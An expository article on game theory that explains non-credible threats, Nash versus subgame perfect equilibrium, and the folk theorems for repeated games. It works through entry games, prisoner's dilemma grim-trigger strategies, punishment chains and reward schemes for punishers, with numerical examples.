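# Non-credible threats in repeated games with incomplete information, and what subgame perfection changes

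## Threats, Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on the choices of all the players. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation round after round, so they can reward or punish each other for past behavior. Two firms may both keep their prices high without outside enforcement because each expects that undercutting the other would start a price war.

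But a price war also hurts the firm that wages it, which may prefer to let the matter drop. Game theorists call a threat non-credible if the threatener would not want to carry it out when the moment came. Such a threat can still support a stable pattern of play under the older and weaker definition of stability, Nash equilibrium. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter definition, now called subgame perfect equilibrium, to exclude equilibria that depend on non-credible threats. The analysis is harder when players have incomplete information, meaning that at least one does not know what another wants.

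### An entry game with two equilibria

One market and two firms are enough to show the problem. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses Selten's chain-store game, in which an incumbent has a market to itself. An entrant moves first and either stays out or enters. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates it or fights, for instance by slashing prices. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent has nothing to decide.

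Payoffs are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for a player. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates, the entrant gets 1/2 and the incumbent gets 0. If the entrant enters and the incumbent fights, the entrant gets −1/2 and the incumbent gets −1.

A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where that player might have to move, including points that play may never reach. The incumbent therefore has a strategy even if the entrant stays out. The table lists the payoffs for each pair of strategies, with the entrant's first.

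| | Incumbent plans to accommodate | Incumbent plans to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 1/2, 0 | −1/2, −1 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may randomise. The entry game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomisation.

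In the entry equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, since the entrant earns 1/2 and would get 0 by staying out, while the incumbent earns 0 and would get −1 by fighting.

In the deterrence equilibrium, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant earns 0 and would get −1/2 by entering. The incumbent earns 2 under either plan when the entrant stays out, so it gains nothing by switching. The other two cells are not equilibria. If the incumbent plans to accommodate and the entrant stays out, the entrant would gain by entering. If the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant enters, the incumbent would gain by accommodating.

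A threat can deter entry even if the entrant is not certain it will be carried out. If the entrant puts probability p on a fight, its expected payoff from entering is 1/2 − p, so it has no reason to enter when p is at least 1/2.

### Why the threat is empty, and why Nash equilibrium lets it through

Suppose that in the deterrence equilibrium the entrant comes in anyway. The incumbent can no longer get its payoff of 2. It gets 0 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights, so it accommodates. The entrant can work this out beforehand, so it should expect 1/2 from entering and 0 from staying out, and therefore enter. The deterrence equilibrium holds only because the entrant expects the incumbent to fight, which the incumbent would not choose to do once entry had happened.

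Announcing the threat more forcefully would not make it credible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, analyses a similar entry game and notes that the entrant would ignore such a warning. If the incumbent could sign a contract that forced it to fight entry, the entrant would stay out, and the incumbent would collect 2 instead of 0 without having to fight. Rasmusen recommends modelling any such power to commit as an explicit earlier move. If we instead accept every Nash equilibrium, as though players could commit to anything, we cannot model players who can commit to some actions but not others.

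Let q be the probability that the entrant enters. The incumbent's expected payoff is 2(1 − q) − q if it plans to fight and 2(1 − q) if it plans to accommodate, a difference of q. Any positive q therefore makes the plan to fight strictly worse. When q is 0, the two plans give the same payoff because the incumbent never has to respond to entry, so the definition of Nash equilibrium does not rule out the threat to fight.

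So two mistaken plans can sustain each other, an insight that Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, credit to Selten. The incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight if the entrant stays out, and staying out is sensible if the incumbent plans to fight. The incumbent's reply to entry is off path here, meaning that it belongs to a history that occurs only if someone deviates from the equilibrium strategies. On-path histories occur when everyone follows those strategies. More generally, van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that a strategy that is optimal before play begins is also optimal at every point that play reaches with positive probability. It need not be optimal at points that play does not reach.

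### Selten's remedy

Selten extended the equilibrium test to points in the game that play never reaches. A subgame is a part of a game that one can treat as a game in its own right. It starts at a single point that the player who moves there can identify, and it contains everything that can follow. Whenever a player moves in a subgame, that player must be able to tell that play is inside it. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it.

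The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's decision after entry. Only the incumbent moves in the second, so the Nash equilibrium there is its best choice, which is to accommodate. The plan to fight is therefore not subgame perfect, and only the equilibrium with entry remains. In a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibria by solving the last decisions first and working back to the start.

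Ten years after his first paper, Selten found his definition inadequate. He had originally called these equilibria "perfect", but in Selten (1975), *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he judged that word premature, renamed them "subgame perfect", and kept "perfect" for a stricter concept. A small variation on the entry game shows the problem. Suppose the incumbent writes its reply to entry in a sealed letter, without knowing what the entrant has done. The payoff table stays the same, but the incumbent no longer has a decision point at which it knows that entry has occurred. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so the deterrence equilibrium counts as subgame perfect. Van Damme makes the same point with a slightly larger example and concludes that subgame perfection is necessary but not sufficient for a self-enforcing agreement.

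Selten's stricter test assumes that players make mistakes with small probabilities, so play occasionally reaches every point in the game. It keeps only the equilibria that are limits of equilibrium play as the mistakes become rarer. With mistakes, q is always above 0, so the incumbent does better by writing "accommodate" in its letter.

Critics also object that backward induction requires players to keep believing that an opponent is rational even after that opponent has done something no rational player would do. This objection has little force in the one-shot entry game, because the incumbent compares 0 with −1 whatever it thinks of the entrant, and the entrant only has to trust the incumbent to make one sensible choice. The objection is stronger in long games, and van Damme reports that Selten himself doubted whether backward induction was a good guide to behaviour when a chain store plays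 the entry game against a series of entrants.

### Repeating the game

In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on, perhaps without end. The players' actions in round t form the list aᵗ. The history at the start of round t is the record of actions in all earlier rounds, hᵗ = (a⁰, a¹, …, aᵗ⁻¹). In the simplest case, every player can see the whole history.

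A strategy in the repeated game assigns an action to every possible history, including those the strategy itself would prevent. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. In *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) cites a count of more than two billion for a player who chooses between two actions in each of five rounds. One of the simplest strategies is grim trigger, which follows the agreed play until someone deviates and then punishes forever. If the threat deters deviation, the punishment is never carried out.

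Each history starts a new subgame, as Slantchev (2004) explains in the lecture notes *Game Theory*. Subgame perfection therefore requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game after every history, including those the players do not expect. A punishment must be one that the punishers would choose to carry out after a deviation.

To compare streams of payoffs, the theory uses a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. Patient players have a δ close to 1. A constant chance that the game will end after each round lowers δ in the same way as impatience. If player i earns gᵢ(aᵗ) in round t, the discounted sum is

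gᵢ(a⁰) + δgᵢ(a¹) + δ²gᵢ(a²) + … = Σ δᵗgᵢ(aᵗ).

A player who gets c in every round has a sum of c/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1 and is awkward to set beside the payoffs of a single round. Multiplying by (1 − δ) cures this. The average payoff is

(1 − δ) Σ δᵗgᵢ(aᵗ),

and for a constant stream it is just c. Take an incumbent that fights once, at −1, and then has its market to itself, at 2, in all later rounds. Its average payoff is −(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3δ − 1. With δ = 0.9 that comes to 1.7, far more than the 0 it would get by accommodating in every round. With δ below 1/3 it is negative, and the fight is a bad investment even if it does frighten everyone off.

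How hard can players punish? The limit is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff).

In the entry game both minmax payoffs are 0. If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant's best reply is to stay out, and if the entrant comes in, the incumbent's best reply is to accommodate. Randomising can make a punishment harsher. *Repeated Games* (Manea 2016) gives the example of matching pennies, where one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A punisher who must choose heads or tails outright leaves the opponent a sure win of 1, while a punisher who tosses the coin holds the opponent to 0 on average. Except where players can coordinate through private signals, no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives anyone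 less than their minmax payoff, because each player can make the best reply in every round to what the others are about to do.

An individually rational payoff is one above the player's minmax payoff. If the entrant stays out in even rounds and enters unopposed in odd ones, patient players average about 1/4 and 1, which is individually rational for both. The incumbent would like the entrant to stay out more often, and the entrant would like to enter every time, so keeping them to this pattern requires a threat.

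### Unknown payoffs and the choice among equilibria

So far each firm has known the other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, took up the case where they do not. This case had seemed intractable because my choice depends on what I think you want, on what I think you think I want, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding a first move in which chance, called Nature, draws a type for each player. A type is the player's private information, usually their own payoffs or patience. Everyone knows the probabilities of the draw, called the prior, but each player sees only their own type. Players who are unsure which game they are in thus become players in one larger, known game who have missed part of an earlier move, and the usual equilibrium analysis applies. In Kreps and Wilson's version of the entry game,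 the incumbent is either the weak type described above or a strong type that prefers to fight, with 0 from fighting and −1 from accommodating. If the weak type accommodates, an entrant facing a single round enters as long as it thinks the probability of the strong type is less than one half. In longer games of this sort few proper subgames remain, because later entrants still do not know which type they face, so theorists use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which adds beliefs about types to the strategies.

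With or without such uncertainty, a repeated game usually has many equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) restates the classical result that, if players are patient enough, any feasible and individually rational list of average payoffs arises in some Nash equilibrium, in which the other players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff forever. They note that these strategies need not be subgame perfect, since the other players may not want to carry out the punishment.

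Equilibrium selection here means finding a principled reason to discard some equilibria when a game has many. Specialists often reserve "selection" for narrowing the prediction to a single equilibrium, and call the removal of unreasonable ones "refinement". Credibility is a reason for refinement. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared with Nash and Harsanyi, Mäler said that excluding empty threats and promises allowed stronger predictions. Discarding an equilibrium does not always rule out its outcome. In the one-shot entry game, removing the empty threat also removes deterrence, but in a repeated game a different, credible punishment may support the same play.

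Players who begin unsure of each other may also learn as they play. Their learning outcome is what they end up believing about types, states of the world or strategies, together with the play they settle into. Play can settle while some of the beliefs behind it are wrong. For example, an entrant that expects a fight and stays out in every round never sees how the incumbent would have replied. Van Damme describes self-confirming equilibrium, a looser notion than Nash equilibrium that covers such cases. In it, players hold correct beliefs about what happens on the path of play but may disagree about what would happen off it. If they observe only outcomes, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

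## Permanent punishment after a deviation: two worked examples

Subgame perfection requires a Nash equilibrium after every history. An infinitely repeated game has infinitely many histories, and after each one a player could deviate once, every third round, or forever, so nobody can check every case directly. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, explains the standard shortcut of checking only one deviation at a time.

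### The one-shot deviation principle

A player makes a one-shot deviation by choosing a different action after one history and following the original strategy after every other history. According to the one-shot deviation principle, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain from a one-shot deviation after any history. The gain is measured from that history onward, so a profitable deviation violates the condition even if the equilibrium strategies would never lead to that history.

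A profile with a profitable one-shot deviation is not subgame perfect. Conversely, if a profile is not subgame perfect, some player has a profitable one-shot deviation. To see why, suppose that after some history a player, Ann, can gain ε by deviating in many rounds. Payoffs in each round are bounded and future payoffs are discounted, so her changes after some round T are together worth less than ε/2. She can drop them and still gain. Now consider the last round in which her remaining plan departs from the strategy. If that departure raises her payoff by itself, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If not, she loses nothing by dropping it, and the same reasoning applies to the departure before it. She cannot drop every departure this way, because the plan gives her a gain and following the strategy gives none. So at least one departure must be a profitable one-shot deviation.

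No equally simple shortcut exists for Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies can fail to be a Nash equilibrium even when no one-shot deviation pays on path. Ali has students check this with tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous action. In Ali's game, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with −1. If Ann defects once and then goes back to tit-for-tat, she and Bob take turns defecting, and she averages (4 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is at most 3 if δ is at least 1/4. If she defects forever, she averages 4 − 3δ, which is at most 3 only if δ is at least 1/3. So at δ = 0.3 a single defection does not pay but permanent defection does. A check for Nash equilibrium therefore has to consider whole alternative strategies, whereas a check for subgame perfection can go one history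 at a time.

### Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma

Ali's game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. The version below uses rounder numbers and lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Ann defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the stage game, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

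Suppose they play forever and both use grim trigger, so a defection by either sets off the punishment. To see whether this is subgame perfect, we need to check what Ann would do if nobody has defected so far and what she would do if somebody has. Bob's position is the same.

If nobody has defected, Ann averages 1 by cooperating. If she defects, she gets 2 in the current round and 0 in every later round, an average of 2(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting averages 0.2 when δ = 0.9 but 1.2 when δ = 0.4, so she would defect in the second case.

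If somebody has defected, Bob will defect in every later round whatever Ann does. If she defects too, she averages 0. If she cooperates for one round, she gets −1 and then 0 forever, which averages only −(1 − δ). Neither player therefore has a profitable one-shot deviation after any history when δ ≥ 1/2, so grim trigger is subgame perfect for those values. It also needs δ ≥ 1/2 to be a Nash equilibrium, so requiring the threat to be credible does not raise the minimum δ here.

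Fudenberg and Maskin note that when δ is below 1/2, the only equilibrium of the repeated game is defection in every round, and that many others appear as soon as δ reaches 1/2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the other player cooperates in return a round later, that gain is worth 2δ today, which is less than the loss of 1 when δ is below 1/2.

The exact wording of the strategy also matters. Slantchev describes a naive grim trigger, under which players punish the other's defections but ignore their own. Suppose Bob defects in round 0 while Ann cooperates. In round 1 Ann defects to punish him, but Bob cooperates because he has never seen her defect. He gets −1 in that round and 0 afterwards, whereas defecting in round 1 as well would have given him 0 from then on. The naive strategy is therefore not subgame perfect at any δ below 1, although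 it produces the same cooperation on path and is a Nash equilibrium for δ ≥ 1/2. Subgame perfection requires the offender's behavior during the punishment to be optimal, as well as the punisher's.

Grim trigger also depends on there being no known last round. In a last round, nobody can threaten later punishment, so both players defect. Since they will defect there whatever happens in the round before, the threat has no force in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, describes such threats as "false" and gives this as the reason for studying infinite repetition, which he admits is an unrealistic assumption but a useful approximation. The threat can work even if the game will eventually end, as long as there is always a good enough chance of another round.

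### Friedman's theorem

Mutual defection worked as a punishment because it is an equilibrium of the stage game. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) extended this method to any stage-game equilibrium. ("Supergame" is an older name for an infinitely repeated game.) Suppose each player i gets eᵢ in such an equilibrium, and some feasible list of payoffs gives each player i more, uᵢ > eᵢ. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each player i's average payoff is uᵢ.

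The strategies are a generalised grim trigger. The players choose the actions that yield the payoffs uᵢ until someone deviates, and from then on they play the stage-game equilibrium in every round. Let dᵢ be the most that player i can get in one round by deviating. Then a deviation is worth at most (1 − δ)dᵢ + δeᵢ, and it does not pay if

δ ≥ (dᵢ − uᵢ)/(dᵢ − eᵢ).

The right-hand side is below 1 because uᵢ exceeds eᵢ. In the prisoner's dilemma it is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2, as before.

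That leaves the histories in which someone has deviated. In these, the others' future play no longer depends on what player i does today, so player i can do no better than to choose the best action for the current round, as everyone already does in a stage-game equilibrium. Nobody has to reward or threaten the punishers to make them carry out the punishment. Modica (2025) applies the same short argument to games with any number of rounds, finite or infinite. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that Friedman explicitly discussed only Nash equilibria, but the strategies he proposed are also subgame perfect.

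Returning permanently to the stage-game equilibrium can be too mild a punishment to deter a deviation. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If one firm could commit to its output first, it would produce a large amount and leave the other with less profit than in the stage-game equilibrium, where both choose at once. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome. The other firm would earn more in the stage-game equilibrium, so the threat of returning to it cannot deter that firm from deviating from the Stackelberg outcome.

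In the prisoner's dilemma this weakness disappears. A player who always defects gets at least 0, and the other player can hold them to 0 by defecting, so the minmax payoff is 0, which is also the payoff from mutual defection. No punishment can be harsher than that in the long run. Subgame perfection therefore excludes no Nash equilibrium payoffs in this game, whatever the value of δ, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) show in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*. In any Nash equilibrium, we can keep the play on path and replace whatever would follow a deviation with mutual defection forever. The new threat deters deviation at least as well as the old one, and the players would carry it out.

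### The Nash folk theorem and its proof

In other games, opponents can push a player's payoff well below what that player would get in any stage-game equilibrium. The folk theorem for Nash equilibrium uses such punishments to show that patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

The proof that Fudenberg and Maskin give in their 1986 paper takes a few lines. Choose actions that yield the desired payoffs uᵢ. If no single combination of actions does so, let the players condition their actions on a random draw that everyone can see, such as the roll of a die, so that the payoffs come out right on average. Everyone follows this plan until one player, i, deviates. From then on the others use the strategies that hold i to the minmax payoff vᵢ, and they do so forever, while i makes the best reply. If two players happen to deviate at once, everyone ignores it, which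 is harmless because a player who contemplates a deviation in a Nash equilibrium takes it for granted that the others comply. Where the players choose the same actions in every round, a deviation is worth at most (1 − δ)dᵢ + δvᵢ, and it does not pay if

δ ≥ (dᵢ − uᵢ)/(dᵢ − vᵢ).

This is Friedman's condition with the minmax payoff vᵢ in place of the equilibrium payoff eᵢ. No equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax payoff, so the punishment is at least as harsh as Friedman's and the theorem covers at least as many payoffs.

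The proof checks only whether the deviator gains. It leaves out the punishers' incentives, and this is the gap that Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge.

### A threat that fails

Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which the gap is wide. C and D are only labels for two actions here, and D does not mean defection for private gain.

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
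| Ann plays D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better with C whatever the other does. If the other plays C, C gives 1 and D gives −2. If the other plays D, C gives 0 and D gives −1. The only stage-game equilibrium is therefore for both to play C, which gives them 1 each. If Ann plays C, Bob can lower her payoff from 1 to 0 by playing D, but this lowers his own payoff by 3, from 1 to −2. Ann can always get at least 0 by playing C, and Bob can keep her from getting more by playing D, so her minmax payoff is 0, as is his.

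Suppose the players agree to follow a public draw made before each round. With probability 0.6 it comes up C and both play C, and with probability 0.4 it comes up D and both play D. Each player expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 per round. Both would be better off playing C in every round, but the agreement is a good test because 0.2 lies above the minmax payoff of 0, so the Nash folk theorem applies to it. Friedman's theorem does not apply, because returning to the stage-game equilibrium would raise each player's payoff from 0.2 to 1 and so would not punish a deviation.

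The threat in the folk theorem is that if one player deviates, the other will play D forever. The deviator's best reply is to play C forever, which gives a payoff of 0 per round.

When the draw comes up C, Ann has no temptation, since C is her best action anyway. When it comes up D, she has to accept −1 in the current round in return for an expected 0.2 in every later one. That is worth

−(1 − δ) + 0.2δ = 1.2δ − 1.

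If she plays C instead, she gets 0 in that round. Bob then plays D in every later round, so she cannot get more than 0 in any of them, whatever she plays. The most she can get by deviating is therefore 0, and she complies if 1.2δ − 1 ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 5/6. With δ = 0.9, complying is worth 0.08. Bob faces the same choice, so the agreement backed by this threat is a Nash equilibrium for every δ from 5/6 up.

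Now suppose that the draw comes up D and Ann plays C all the same. From the next round on, Bob's strategy is to play D forever while Ann plays C. He gets −2 in every round and she gets 0, so the punishment hurts him more than it hurts her. If Bob makes a one-shot deviation and plays C for a single round, he gets 1 in that round and −2 afterwards. His average payoff is then

(1 − δ) − 2δ = 1 − 3δ,

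which exceeds −2 by 3(1 − δ). The gain is positive for every δ below 1, so the strategies fail the one-shot test however patient the players are. If he gives up the punishment altogether he gets 1 in every round.

The plan also fails if Ann plays D as well, so that a deviation leads to both players choosing D forever. Bob would then lose only 1 a round, but either player could get 0 by switching to C. Neither could be made worse off for switching, because the plan already has the other playing D in every later round.

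Like the entrant in the entry game, Ann can foresee this, so she has no reason to accept −1 when the draw is D.

In Ali's game "Destroy the World", the agreement is sensible, but the threat behind it is still not credible. The problem therefore doesn't depend on a strange agreement like the earlier one, which has both players hurting themselves in two rounds out of five.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
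|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Ann plays D | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

The agreement is for Ann to play U and Bob to play L, for 5 each. Ann could get 6 by playing D. Under the Nash folk theorem, Bob threatens to respond by playing R forever, which leaves her with 0 whatever she does. Her deviation is worth 6(1 − δ), so she complies if δ is at least 1/6. This threshold is low because the threat is so severe. But to carry it out, Bob would have to accept −10 in every round when he could have at least 2. Friedman's method also fails, because in the stage-game equilibrium Ann plays D and Bob plays L, which gives Ann 6 instead of the 5 she gets under the agreement. Ali remarks that economists seldom apply the Nash version of the folk theorem because punishments of this sort are implausible.

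### When a permanent punishment is credible

The table compares the punisher's position in the three games after the other player has deviated. The fourth column shows the punisher's payoff in a round if only the punisher stops punishing and the other player continues as planned.

| Game and permanent threat | Nash equilibrium if | Punisher's payoff per round | Payoff in a round from stopping alone |
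|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | δ ≥ 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Fudenberg and Maskin's game, punisher plays D | δ ≥ 5/6 | −2 | 1 |
| Ali's game, Bob plays R | δ ≥ 1/6 | −10 | 2 or 5 |

All three punishments leave the punisher worse off than before the deviation, but this does not undermine the threats. A threat's credibility depends on whether the punisher could do better by stopping, given how the other player will behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob loses 1 a round when cooperation ends, but he cannot recover it by himself, since he would get −1 by cooperating while Ann defects.

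A permanent punishment is credible if it consists of playing a stage-game equilibrium forever, because nobody can gain by abandoning it. The threat is suspect if carrying it out leaves the punisher with less than stopping would. It is certainly not credible if refusing to punish also has no consequences, as in the proof of the Nash folk theorem, where the strategies contain no response to a punisher who gives up. To make such a punishment credible, the strategies would have to penalize the punisher for refusing or reward the punisher for going through with it.

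When a threat is not credible, another threat can sometimes support the same payoffs. The agreement worth 0.2 a round does not need the threat of D forever. The players can sustain it by threatening a single round in which both play D, repeated if either refuses. Rubinstein found a case with no such substitute, in a model where players compare running totals of payoffs without discounting. In his example, one player gets 1 in every round and could get 2 by deviating. The other could respond by holding the deviator to 0, which is enough for a Nash equilibrium. But in a subgame perfect equilibrium the second player always makes the best reply to what the first is currently doing, so the deviator gets 2 a round. Such cases arise only when the agreed outcome gives some player no more than their minmax payoff, and Rubinstein concluded that in his model subgame perfection changes the possible outcomes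 only "marginally".

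## How a punishment is made credible, and when it cannot be

The simplest way to make players carry out a punishment that lowers their own payoff is to punish anyone who refuses. But whoever has to punish the refuser may be just as reluctant, so a third punishment has to back the second, a fourth the third, and so on. Whether these threats are credible depends on how much payoff each punisher gives up and how patient the players are.

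### Escalating punishments

In the 1970s Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Rubinstein, showed that the chain of punishments is credible if players do not discount the future at all. When a player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff just long enough to cancel the gain, and then everyone returns to the agreed play. Anyone who refuses to punish is held to the minmax payoff for long enough to make refusing unprofitable, and the same applies to anyone who refuses to carry out that punishment, and so on.

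Suppose Ann and Bob play the earlier game with C and D, follow a public draw for an average of 0.2 each per round, and add up their payoffs without discounting. Ann gains 1 if she plays C when the draw says D. Bob can respond by playing D alone, which gives her 0 a round instead of 0.2, so he needs 5 rounds to cancel her gain. He gets −2 in each of them, so Ann has to threaten to hold him to 0 for 59 rounds if he refuses to punish her. Over the round in which he would refuse and the 59 after it, he then gets a total of 1 whether he punishes her or not. Ann would lose so much by carrying out that threat that Bob would have to back it with a threat of 653 rounds, and the next threat in the chain lasts 7,187. Each punishment is about eleven times as long as the one it enforces, because a round of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 2.2 and the victim's by only 0.2.

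Without discounting, a threatened punishment can be of any length. With discounting, even an endless punishment lowers a player's total payoff by only a limited amount, because rounds far in the future hardly count. At δ = 0.99, Bob's first punishment has to last at least 6 rounds and Ann's threat against him at least 117. A player who has to play D alone for 117 rounds before the agreement resumes averages about −1.3. No threat can induce a player to accept that, because playing C in every round guarantees at least 0. A higher δ makes only a few more threats in the chain credible. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the required δ rises towards 1 with each further threat, so no δ below 1 makes the whole chain credible.

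### Punishing each other at once

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the chain with a single response. After any deviation by either player, both minmax each other for T rounds and then return to the agreed play. If either deviates during those rounds, the T rounds start again.

Let xᵢ be what player i gets in a round in which both are minmaxing. At the start of the punishment, player i's average payoff is

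pᵢ = (1 − δᵀ)xᵢ + δᵀuᵢ,

where uᵢ is the agreed payoff. The punishment has to be harsh enough to deter the original deviation, so (1 − δ)dᵢ + δpᵢ must not exceed uᵢ, where dᵢ is again the most that i can get in one round by deviating. It also has to be mild enough that both players will go through with it. A player who refuses gets at most the minmax payoff vᵢ in that round, since the other player is still minmaxing, and then faces the whole punishment again. Refusing therefore does not pay as long as pᵢ is at least vᵢ. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that sufficiently patient players can always find a T that meets both requirements. In two-player games, then, every feasible and individually rational payoff is a subgame perfect equilibrium payoff at high enough δ.

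In the game with C and D, one round of punishment is enough. Suppose Ann has played C when the draw was D. Both must play D in the next round, and then the agreement resumes. This is worth 1.2δ − 1 to each of them, or 0.08 at δ = 0.9, the same as when the draw is D. If Bob plays C instead, he gets 0 in that round but still has the round of D ahead of him, so his payoff is 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072. Refusing only delays the round of D and the return to 0.2 a round. Ann's calculation is the same. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect for δ ≥ 5/6, the same range in which the empty threat of D forever gave a Nash equilibrium, so making the threat credible requires no extra patience here.

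In the "Destroy the World" game, Bob's empty threat to play R forever stops Ann from taking 6 instead of the agreed 5 at any δ of at least 1/6. In a credible version, the players minmax each other for one round, which gives Ann 0 and Bob −10, and then return to 5 each. Bob can always get at least 2 a round by playing L, so he goes along only if −10(1 − δ) + 5δ ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 4/5. No other scheme can lower this threshold, because no future play can give him more than 5 a round. Below 4/5, Bob never plays R in a subgame perfect equilibrium, so Ann takes 6 in every round. For δ between 1/6 and 4/5, the agreement is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome but not a subgame perfect one.

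### Paying the punishers

With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to minmax everyone else at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward the punishers. If Carol deviates, Ann and Bob minmax her for long enough to cancel her gain. All three then switch permanently to a new plan that gives Carol somewhat less than she had before and gives Ann and Bob a small bonus. If Ann refuses to take part, she becomes the target, and the plan that follows her punishment leaves out her bonus.

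Punishing lasts a fixed number of rounds, but the bonus for punishing lasts forever, so patient players gain from carrying it out. For example, a punisher who gives up 3 a round for five rounds and then gains 0.1 a round does at least as well by punishing if 0.1δ⁵ ≥ 3(1 − δ⁵), which holds when the discount factor δ is about 0.994 or higher.

The scheme works only if the players can raise Ann's payoff without also raising Carol's. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this by assuming full dimensionality, which for three players means that the feasible payoffs fill a solid region of three-dimensional space rather than a flat sheet or a line. Under this condition, the folk theorem holds for subgame perfect equilibrium with any number of players. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) also ends its punishments with a reward phase of the same kind.

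The rewards also solve a problem that arises when punishers have to randomise. A player will randomise between two actions only if both are equally good, but during a punishment one action often gives the punisher a higher immediate payoff than the other. Making the punisher's later reward depend on which action was played can cancel this difference.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that full dimensionality can be replaced by a weaker condition, that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of scale and starting point. If Ann and Bob have equivalent payoffs, any future that is worse for Ann is also worse for Bob, so the others cannot threaten Ann separately for failing to punish him. If no two players have equivalent payoffs, there is a plan for each player that is worse for that player than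 any of the other players' plans. They also prove that the condition is necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest payoffs at the same time, and they correct a small error in the 1986 construction, which overlooked target payoffs on the lower edge of the feasible set.

### One punishment per player

These constructions all assume very patient players. Dilip Abreu found in the 1980s that, for any given δ, every subgame perfect outcome can be supported by strategies that name just one punishment for each player, whatever that player did wrong. If Ann deviates, play switches to the subgame perfect equilibrium that is worst for her, and if she deviates again during this punishment, it starts over. Game theorists call such strategies simple penal codes. They work because the game that remains after any round is the same as the game at the start, so Ann's worst equilibrium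 is always available, and it deters any deviation that a milder credible punishment would deter. The escalating chain is not a simple penal code, because its punishments depend on how many players have already refused.

The argument relies on the players moving simultaneously in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004) show in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* that it breaks down if one player can react to another within the round. In their main example, Ann moves first, and Bob can respond only if she chooses R.

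| Ann's action | Bob's reply | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | none | −1 | 10 |
| R | accepts | 5 | 5 |
| R | resists | 0 | 3 |
| S | none | 2 | 2 |

In a second and last round, the two play a coordination game that pays both the same amount. With a public draw, its equilibria can give them any amount between 1 and 5. The payoffs of the two rounds are added together. The aim is to get Ann to choose L.

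If Ann chooses L and the best second round follows, her total is −1 + 5 = 4. If she chooses R and Bob accepts, she gets at least 5 + 1 = 6, so Bob has to resist to deter her. Resisting lowers his payoff by 2, so he does it only if the second round then gives him at least 3, which is 2 more than the worst one. But if it gives Ann more than 4, she prefers R to L. The second round after R therefore has to give each player between 3 and 4. After S, Ann already has 2, so the second round can give each player at most 2, which means that no single punishment can deter both R and S.

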